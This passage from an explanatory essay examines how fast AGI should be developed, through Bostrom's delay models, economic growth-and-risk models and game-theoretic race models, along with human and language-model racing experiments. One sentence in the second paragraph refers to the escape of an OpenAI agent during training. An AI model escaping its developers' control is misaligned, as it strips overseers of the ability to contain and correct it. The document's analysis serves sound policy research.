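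Bostrom summarizes his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth," which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to slow down before full deployment. He adds that he isn't endorsing any particular policy, since a badly run pause could be worse than none. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military projects, or become permanent. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, and AI might then advance in one dangerous leap when the pause ended.

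The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on assumptions that Bostrom chose rather than measured. OpenAI's experience that its best safety work came from its most capable models gives some support to the assumption of a burst of safety progress. But Bostrom's models place the risk of AI catastrophe at launch and treat a finished system as harmless until then. If much of that risk comes from training, as the escape of OpenAI's agent suggests, a developer that rushes to build AGI has already taken much of the risk before its pause begins.

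### Objections to the comparison

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it ignores future generations, whom many living people care about, and that it measures people's well-being when it should consult their preferences. He expects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient chooses the operation and risks one life, whereas a developer would risk eight billion lives without having asked most of those people.

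Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way to deflect criticism. In Häggström's view, readers will conclude that AI should hurry, and if anyone objects, Bostrom can say that he only worked out what one moral view implies.

Other critics question the outcomes in the model. Some survivors might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Biotechnology might lengthen lives without superintelligence, and Bostrom considers that only as a variation on his main results. The benefits might also go to only a few people. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of the population that dies. Under his first model, killing 97% of humanity for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42.

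Bostrom has replied that he considers the person-affecting view one part of a plausible morality, not his overall view, and that he thinks it useful to study each part separately. He agrees that caring about one's children is a reason to wait, but adds that people also love their parents, who would gain from faster AI development. He argues that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than as if they served everyone who might ever live. He accepts that better longevity medicine would justify a longer delay, but points out that the field has progressed slowly.

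Bostrom's paper considers only existing people, as its title indicates, and it is legitimate to work out what a moral view implies. But the results are very sensitive to that restriction. When a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, a fairly small concern for later generations is enough to double the delay. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations, they could wait 19.6 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of 19%.

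### Counting people who don't exist yet

Bostrom himself is largely responsible for the opposite argument. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in our galaxy's supercluster if humanity settled it. Even on his most conservative assumptions, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing extinction risk matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

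He hasn't clearly reversed himself. The 2003 paper already said that someone who counts only existing people would have to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the benefits arrive. The 2026 paper makes that comparison and defers the question of future people.

The worked example shows how far apart the two views can be. For a person who counts all future lives equally and sees no other threat to humanity, d might be one billionth. If the same person thinks something else has a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, d is about 0.001. Again the starting risk is 20%:

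| Value lost per year of delay (d) | Best delay if k = 0.5 | Best delay if k = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 years | none |
| 2% | 3.3 years | none |
| 0.1% | 9 years | 46 years |
| One billionth | 37 years | 322 years |

When safety research is productive, even someone who cares about the next billion years would be content with a delay of a few decades. When it is slow, some people would launch AI today and others would wait for centuries. Threats other than AI matter a great deal to anyone who counts future people, because they are the main drawback of waiting.

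### Growth and risk in economics

Economists usually describe the benefit of AI as higher consumption, and ask how much extinction risk that would be worth. In the first model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), using AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance per year of ending humanity. Jones admits he made up the 1% figure.

His rule is to keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the ratio of growth to risk, which here is 10. In the United States that value is now about six, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less use for extra money, so the figure rises. How soon it reaches 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a measure of risk aversion called γ.

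If γ is 1, people should use AI for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk would be 5, below today's value of life, and people should not use AI at all.

Jones's other model has a single extinction risk at the start, after which growth is permanently faster. With γ at 2, people should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for growth of 10% a year. Even infinite consumption would raise the limit only to 7.1%, because the benefit people get from extra consumption is limited. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Jones writes that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so diminishing returns to wealth don't affect the trade-off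 between them. His work and Bostrom's suggest that the argument for taking large risks depends much more on longer lives than on greater wealth.

Jones also found that giving more weight to the future can favour taking the risk. In his example with infinite consumption and halved mortality, it raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, since all later generations live longer too. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people can wait until AI is safer, later generations can have the longer lives without the 91% risk. Jones acknowledges leaving out this possibility. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, though many people would think extinction worse.

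Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, ask what faster technological progress does to the total risk of a catastrophe over all time. They begin with a world that has only state hazard. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level and Ȧ the speed of progress, the total hazard is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / Ȧ dA

Doubling the speed of progress at every level of technology halves the time spent at each level, and so halves X if X is finite. Permanent stagnation is the worst policy, because even a small constant hazard eventually makes a catastrophe certain. Richer societies will also give up more consumption for safety, so the hazard may first rise with technology and then fall, as some economists think pollution does. If so, faster progress brings the safer period sooner.

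These results have exceptions, and AI may well be one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which precautions improve on a fixed schedule, however fast technology advances. Slow progress then leaves humanity a chance of surviving forever, but faster progress removes that chance because dangerous technology arrives before the precautions do. Step hazard also weakens the argument. In the simplest case, speed has no direct effect on the total risk. Going faster can raise the total risk if running experiments simultaneously is more dangerous than running them one at a time. According to a passage from a later version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the safest speed remains above zero as long as there is any state hazard.

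Their December 2025 abstract concludes that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to that rate, beyond which more wealth comes with more risk. The 2024 version was about speeding up all sectors equally, so it offers much less support for speeding up AI alone, since defences against engineered diseases, for example, might not keep up.

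Societies may also fail to pay for safety when they can afford it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) points out that a lack of coordination could prevent the later fall in risk, and that people may permanently set an AI's values before they realise that growth is making the AI dangerous.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a different economic reason for going slowly. According to Jones's summary of their 2023 working paper, delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best when some of the harm is irreversible. Suppose nobody knows yet whether a new AI system is safe to put in charge of power grids. A country that waits can adopt it later if it proves safe elsewhere, but one that adopts it at once can't undo a disaster. This favours gradual adoption, starting where mistakes do little harm. The argument also separates the pace of adoption from the pace of research, while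 Bostrom's single launch and Jones's choice between now and never combine the two.

### Disagreements about facts and about interests

Some of these disagreements are about facts. The most important is about how much a year of research improves safety, and a close second is whether that research mainly needs time or better models to study. If it mainly needs time, AI resembles the example with fixed dates, and going faster is dangerous. If it mainly needs better models, a long pause at today's level would achieve little and prolong exposure to today's state hazard. How large that hazard is, whether AI would lengthen lives, and whose lives it would lengthen are also factual questions. Researchers can gather evidence on all of these, but probably not enough before developers have to decide.

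Evidence won't settle whether a person who may be born in a thousand years counts as much as one who is dying now, how much impatience is reasonable, or whether a developer may impose a risk on people because it expects them to benefit. People alive today also have different interests. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving priority to the worst off would generally mean developing AI faster. Jones similarly finds that poor people have more reason than rich people to accept risk for the sake of growth.

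Disagreements about whose interests count matter less when safety research reduces risk quickly. If research halves a 50% risk every year, Bostrom's formula gives a delay of almost four years for people who care only about their own life expectancy, and anyone who also cares about later generations would want to wait at least that long. Amodei and Bostrom both estimate that a developer would have a lead of only a few months to use for such a delay.

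## Why might competitors go faster than any of them wants?

A lead of a few months helps with safety only if the leader is willing to use that time for safety work, and a leader that fears being overtaken may not be. Game theorists analyse races like this by looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. Several models of AI races have equilibria that are worse for everybody than some other set of choices.

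### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known of these models. Several developers compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a catastrophe, whatever precautions the losers took.

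Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to everybody. If a rival succeeds, the others get 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. When e is 0, a developer doesn't care who builds the AI as long as it works. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a catastrophe. Enmity can stand for lost profits, or for the fear that a rival would misuse its power.

Suppose that the developers know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if:

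(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, so s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader could take a fifth of all possible precautions and still tie with a runner-up that took none. If e is 1, the leader takes exactly a fifth, and the chance of a catastrophe is 80%. If e is 0.5, the chance is 60%. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

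Developers do worst when they are equally capable. Whatever level of safety two of them share, either can win outright by cutting it slightly, so both keep cutting until they take no precautions, a catastrophe is certain, and each gets 0. If both had taken full precautions, each would have had an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5 even when e is 1. Both would prefer that outcome, but neither can bring it about alone.

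### More rivals and more information

The calculation changes when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the real situation, because developers know what resources they have but not how hard advanced AI is to build. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of a catastrophe in the cases where the developer would have won anyway, which with n developers is one case in n. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss:

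es / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (en)

With more developers in the race, each one is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters, so it has less reason to be careful. Safety also depends on μ. When μ is high, skill mostly decides who wins, and a developer gains little by cutting corners. For an enmity of 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of a catastrophe:

| What each developer knows | Two developers, μ = 1 | Five developers, μ = 1 | Two developers, μ = 5 | Five developers, μ = 5 |
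|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

When capabilities are public, extra developers always raise the danger, because the top two of five are usually closer in capability than two developers racing alone. The average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), where n is the number of developers and their capabilities are drawn uniformly from 0 to μ. But extra developers can lower the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak developers take risks then, and the winner among five is rarely weak.

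In every column of the table, the risk is lowest when developers don't know where they stand relative to each other. A developer without that knowledge has to allow for being far ahead or hopelessly behind, and in both cases cutting corners would gain it nothing. Two developers that know they are level can rule out both cases, so each has more reason to cut corners.

It is less clear whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In the table, public information is safer when μ is 1 and more dangerous when μ is 5. Emery-Xu's later paper, *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found public information less risky unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees a win. Developers that learn they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the safety cuts made by those that learn they are close. So requiring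 developers to publish their models' capabilities could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

Enmity may be easier to change than the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out what a contract could do. Every developer promises that, if it wins, it will give a fraction τ of its profits to good causes. The losers value those gifts too, so losing is less bad compared with winning. If g is how bad a developer considers a donation, on the same scale as enmity, the promise multiplies e by:

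(1 − τ) / (1 − τg)

If the winner gives away half and g is 0.2, a leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 would raise its safety from 20% to 36%. Bova and colleagues found that developers often gain by signing such a contract, and more often when the race is dangerous. The contract takes effect only if everyone signs, so no developer has to make the commitment alone. Its weak point is enforcement, since a developer that wins a race to advanced AI might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

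The model applies only to precautions that slow developers down, such as waiting for tests to finish. It also treats the race as a single decision, so developers cannot see that a rival is being careful and respond by being careful too.

### Racing towards a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models each developer as having a budget instead of a fixed capability. The developer divides the budget between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays arrival. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it does.

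Their most surprising result is that developers still race when there are more than a critical number of them, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value. Below that number, a developer can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt developers whether they competed or not, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

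A simple example makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose two developers are racing. Success is worth 10 to whichever achieves it, a catastrophe costs each of them 20, and the chance of a catastrophe is 40%. Achieving AGI is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20, or −2, so both would be better off if nobody built it. But each developer can decide only for itself:

- If it stays in the race, with an even chance of winning, it can expect 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −5.
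- If it drops out and its rival carries on, it can expect −0.4 × 20 = −8.

A developer that drops out gives up its chance at a prize without reducing the danger. It would bear the cost of a catastrophe either way, so it would make the same choice if that cost were ten times as high. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument about when to deploy AGI, which is that the size of a catastrophe deters no competitor if it would hit them all alike.

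The argument fails if one developer's departure makes the world noticeably safer. If leaving cut the risk from 40% to 20%, it would be worth −4, which is better than −5. Greater danger can therefore stop a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out. A developer's choice depends largely on whether it believes its rivals would carry on just as dangerously without it.

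Bueno de Mesquita thinks the result may also explain why company leaders ask for regulation while spending billions on speed. A common rule would relieve them of pressure that none can escape alone. A company could therefore want such a rule for purely selfish reasons, though this doesn't prove that the leaders who ask for one are sincere.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider what governments might do. Consolidation into fewer, larger developers moves resources from speed to safety, though it also concentrates power. The effect of restricting compute or other resources depends on the number of developers. More resources per developer always bring AGI sooner, but they also make it safer if the number of developers is below the critical number, because there is enough for both speed and safety, and more dangerous if it is above. A limit on compute could therefore make AGI less safe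 in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

A developer can also make the race safer by committing to caution, if its rivals believe the commitment and slow down in response. A cautious public project could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private developers to be more careful. Each of these measures helps only in some circumstances, and we can't tell from the model whether today's AI industry is above or below the critical number.

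Extra competitors don't make every race more dangerous. In an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) studied a race in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all their lives if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises once there are two competitors, and adding more makes the players less reckless. One likely reason is that each player then has a smaller chance of the prize, and so less to gain by risking its life. Rivalry is dangerous in both models, but they differ on whether a sixth developer increases the danger.

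### How unsafe development spreads

Real developers may copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of working out their best response to everyone else. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) simulates a population of 100 developers that behave this way. They race in pairs for a large prize. Safe development costs extra. Unsafe development is v times as fast, but carries a probability p of a setback that wipes out the developer's own earnings. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

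In a short race, the prize is worth much more than anything a developer earns along the way. If a developer that is always safe could earn 1 per step by winning alone, the average earnings per step are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | v(1 − p) | v(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 1/2 is greater than v(1 − p)/2, which means that the risk p is greater than 1 − 1/v. But safety spreads only at a higher risk, because copying favours the strategy that does better on average against both kinds of rival. Safety does better on average if 1/2 is greater than 3v(1 − p)/2, which means that p is greater than 1 − 1/(3v).

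If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, the two limits are a 33% and a 78% risk of a setback. Below 33%, unsafe development is better even for the developers as a group, because they reach the prize sooner. Above 78%, fear of a setback is enough to make them develop safely. Between the limits, they would all earn more if they all developed safely, but unsafe development takes over.

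This middle zone contains two different problems. Up to a risk of about 67%, a developer does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Between 67% and 78%, it does better by being safe if it can count on its rival to be safe too. An agreement would be much easier to keep in that range, because nobody would gain by breaking it alone.

The zone widens when more developers compete. With five in each race, its upper limit rises from 78% to 94%, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones. The lower limit stays at 33%.

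When the prize is very far off, what developers earn along the way matters more, and safe development does better. Han and colleagues found cases where developers are so careful that they end up worse off, and they recommend that regulators encourage risk-taking in those cases. But they measure welfare by developers' average earnings, which leaves out people who don't build AI. Those people could be harmed by risks that benefit developers.

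In another version of the model, one developer's setback also costs its safe rival some or all of its earnings. This didn't change the limits of the middle zone in short races, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one was going to lose the prize anyway and so had almost no earnings to lose. The result is less reassuring than it sounds, since a real catastrophe would take far more from the safe developer than its earnings.

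### An experiment with people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a similar game for money, paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, for an average of nine rounds.

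The player who got furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each. Every round also paid a small amount, with more for choosing Unsafe. Losers faced no setback, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer one and lose everything from the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

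The researchers had registered two predictions in advance. They expected people to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected participants' general willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis, which covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions after the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk. They chose it 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added after seeing the earlier results.

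The clearest other pattern the researchers found was that people followed their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe as after Safe. People who began with an unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later. These findings are exploratory, and they don't establish that one player's choice caused the other's. In the researchers' preplanned statistical model, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the link to the rival's last choice was weaker and fell just short of statistical significance.

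The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this was barely significant, and only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

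### What the game rewards

The payoffs help to explain why a player might follow a rival. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who never change their choice can expect these earnings:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Player always unsafe | 48.6 | 27.2 |

Two safe players each get half the prize and one unit per round, for a total of 50 + 9 = 59. An unsafe player facing a safe one wins the whole prize and 2.4 units per round but has only a 40% chance of keeping them, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × (100 + 21.6) = 48.6. The safe player in that race gets only 0.6 units per round. Two unsafe players tie and earn 2 units per round, again with a 40% chance of keeping them.

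Each player does best by matching the other's choice, so the race is stable when both play Safe or both play Unsafe, though the payoff is more than twice as high when both play Safe. A player who isn't sure about the rival should play Safe only if the chance that the rival will do so is at least 68%. Two players who both want a safe race can end up in an unsafe one because neither trusts the other enough.

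Supporters of racing to AGI often assume a prisoner's dilemma, a harsher situation in which racing is best whatever the other side does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this on the grounds that racing endangers the racer too, that its benefits may be smaller than people think, and that it makes opponents more likely to race. If that is right, the situation is closer to this table, and reassurance between rivals could achieve a lot.

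Mistrust can't fully explain the participants' choices in the experiment. At a maximum risk of 90%, a player choosing between the same two fixed strategies should choose the safe one if there is even a 3% chance that the rival will, yet participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. They had all passed a comprehension test, but with a few pounds at stake, some may have been experimenting or playing to win for its own sake.

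Players could also change their choice from round to round. Against a rival who is always safe, a player who makes one unsafe move followed by eight safe ones wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 60%, that player has only a 6.7% chance of a setback and expects to earn 103, compared with 59 from always being safe. Fernández Domingos and Han found that being always safe is never an equilibrium once players can use strategies like this. A single unsafe move is so tempting because a half-step lead wins the entire prize. Small breaches should be less attractive where a narrow lead is worth less or a rival can respond in time.

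### The same game with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the two-player game with seven language models. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for three of Google's Gemini models. Opus 5 almost always chose Unsafe when the risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is roughly in line with the payoffs. People's choices varied much more than those of any single model.

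These figures are not good evidence of the models' attitudes to safety. Telling a model that it was playing a very cautious or a very daring executive changed its rate of unsafe choices by between 51 and 98 percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. The researchers didn't give the other models that test.

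Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and another small OpenAI model chose it 84% to 87% of the time, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so this is a poor test of whether more developers make a race more dangerous.

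### Private and shared risk

In all these experiments, a setback hits only a player who wins or ties, so a player with a reckless rival can escape the danger by staying slightly behind. In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90% is to start safe and then copy the rival. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy finishes half a step behind and keeps what it has earned. Finishing second would not protect anyone from a shared catastrophe, so the experiments give no evidence about how people behave when a rival's failure would ruin them too.

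A change to the payoffs shows what difference this could make. Suppose each player also has 100 units outside the game, and a setback to either player destroys everything both of them have. If the maximum risk is 60%, and two unsafe players together cause no more risk than one, the expected values over nine rounds are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player always safe | 159 | 42 |
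| Player always unsafe | 89 | 67 |

With more to lose, a player needs only a 26% chance that the rival is safe, instead of 68%, to prefer being safe. But against a rival who is certain to be unsafe, being unsafe is still better by 25 units. That gap stays the same even if the players have a million units outside the game, because a player's own caution doesn't protect against an unsafe rival.

The result changes if each unsafe player adds a separate risk. With two independent risks of 60%, both players would escape a setback only 16% of the time. Against an unsafe rival, being unsafe would then be worth 27 units and being safe 42.

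## Can one developer's restraint slow the others?

A developer has little reason to hold back if it expects its rivals to race regardless, but much more reason if its restraint would lead them to slow down too. Several economists have tried to work out when profit-seeking rivals would slow down in response without being forced.

### Two developers and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers that can each change speed at any moment, anywhere between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A developer's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one.

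No catastrophe can occur while both developers are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, both face a hazard that may grow with the leader's distance above it, and a catastrophe permanently ends both developers' profits. This is a state hazard, which comes from being above the threshold rather than from advancing, so a leader that pauses there remains dangerous until safety catches up.

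If a developer's capability is A and its rival's is B, its profits are proportional to:

e^(αA − βB)

Its own progress at full speed makes its profits grow at the rate α, and its rival's makes them shrink at the smaller rate β. Suppose that both start exactly at the threshold. They can pace, which means advancing at speed g and staying safe, or they can race and accept a hazard λ. Racing raises a developer's speed by 1 − g. If both race, the extra growth in each one's profits is only (1 − g)(α − β), because each also suffers from the other's progress. But if the rival will race regardless, a developer that slows down gives up (1 − g)α and gets nothing back. These two amounts divide the possible hazards into three regions:

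- **Only racing.** If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing pays better even when both do it, and no equilibrium keeps them pacing.
- **Racing or pacing.** Between the two amounts, both developers would be better off pacing, but racing is still the best answer to a rival that always races. Either can be an equilibrium.
- **Only pacing.** If λ is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

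When the hazard grows with distance, λ is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold equally costly.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if each unit of time is taken to be ten years, a developer at full speed raises its own profits by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10% a year. Safety advances at half of full speed. The middle region covers hazards between 5% and 10% a year, and the hazard in the example, which grows with distance, is equivalent to a constant 9% a year. Developers discount future profits at 30% a year. Each developer's business is worth 4.0 years of current profit if both pace from the threshold and 3.45 years if both race.

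Now suppose that one developer is at the threshold and its rival is a year of full-speed work behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival draws level after two years. What the leader gains depends on what happens next:

| Leader | Rival | Value to the leader, in years of current profit |
|---|---|---|
| Races from the start | Races | 3.45 |
| Slows until the rival draws level, then races | Races throughout | 3.40 |
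| Slows until the rival draws level, then paces | Races until level, then paces | 3.70 |

Slowing down is worthwhile for the leader only if the rival stops racing once it has caught up, and the leader must give up its whole lead before it finds out whether the rival will stop. The rival has no reason to slow down earlier, because it isn't the one creating the danger. If it did slow down, the leader would have to wait longer and might decide to race instead.

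Pacing is also harder to start late. If both developers are already above the threshold, they give up growth while they wait for safety to catch up, and the danger continues during the wait. With a constant hazard of 9% a year and the other numbers unchanged, two developers at the same level would rather keep racing than wait if safety needed more than about 15 months to catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because racing then adds less growth. More patient developers are also more willing to pace. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

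The model assumes that developers care only about their own profits. Caring about anyone else would make them more cautious. It also assumes that they agree on how large the hazard is, but real developers disagree. In the example, a developer that believed the hazard was 4% a year would want to race even if its rival offered to pace.

### Restraint that rivals can't see

A developer can match its rival's restraint only if it can observe what the rival is doing, and developers have internal models that outsiders cannot see. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a delay between building a model and deploying it. The model produces profit and danger only once it is deployed, which is also when the rival learns of it. A developer that secretly races during a delay of length L gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and the rival never closes that gap, even if it then races too.

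How long models can stay hidden before pacing collapses depends heavily on the hazard. With the same numbers and a constant hazard of 6% a year, the limit is about ten and a half months. At 9%, it is about six years, because a developer that cheats risks losing more. Above the upper limit of 10%, pacing can last however long disclosure is delayed, and below 5% it fails even if disclosure is instant. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the delay.

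*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models developers that cannot restart once they stop. A developer that stops keeps the profits from what it has built, though its rival's progress erodes them, and the danger ends once both have stopped. If each developer sees immediately when the other stops, then past a certain level of danger, one that is left racing alone would rather stop too. Its rival knows this and can safely stop first, so neither goes beyond that level.

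If news of a stop travels slowly, the developer that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In an example by Fudenberg and Koh, a race leads to catastrophe after one year on average. Stopping together is worth ten years of current profit, and racing forever is worth 1.2 years. Racing forever is then an equilibrium if the news takes more than 15 years to arrive on average. The limit is this long because the technology in the example is extremely dangerous and the developers put a high value on a long, safe future.

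Mistrust is a bigger obstacle. Suppose each developer sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. If detecting a stop takes longer than about 28 months on average, both stopping at once is one possible equilibrium and racing forever is another. If it takes between seven and 28 months, rational developers always race, because each would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, since a rational rival will soon follow. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse unless it cuts the delay to less than seven months.

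### The hurdle for one more month

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, quantifies how reluctant a developer is to wait. In its model, each of N developers chooses a constant share of its compute to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. More capability research brings advanced AI sooner but leaves less time for safety knowledge to accumulate. A catastrophe at any developer ruins them all. If no catastrophe occurs, each developer has a business worth B, and one also wins a commercial prize Π.

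Each month that a developer arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds of winning the prize against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

Let V be the value of a month, meaning how much the total hazard would fall if every developer slowed down enough to arrive a month later. Now suppose that only one of N equally fast developers delays by a month:

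1. The total hazard falls by V/N, because this developer is responsible for only one Nth of it.
2. The developer receives its rewards a month later, which costs it a fraction r of their value, where r is its monthly discount rate.
3. Its chance of winning the prize also falls. This costs it a further fraction κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, or Π/(Π + NB).

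It accepts the delay only if the benefit is at least as large as the two costs:

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, so V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total, an extra month would have to lower the total hazard by 0.0075 + 0.075, or about 0.083, before any of them would wait.

A common rule that slows all three changes both sides of the comparison. The industry counts the whole reduction in hazard, and somebody wins the prize whatever the pace. The hurdle is then just r, or 0.25%, which is 33 times lower. Gan calculates what would happen between the automation of software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work:

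| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% risk are judgements Gan used earlier, taken from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them only "for the sake of example". Gan also assumed that racing developers would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose κ to produce that result. The 8.3% is therefore how strong the incentives would have to be to explain such a race, not an estimate of how strong they are. The 69 months is not a recommended pace,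 because the calculation leaves out what customers would gain from having advanced AI sooner.

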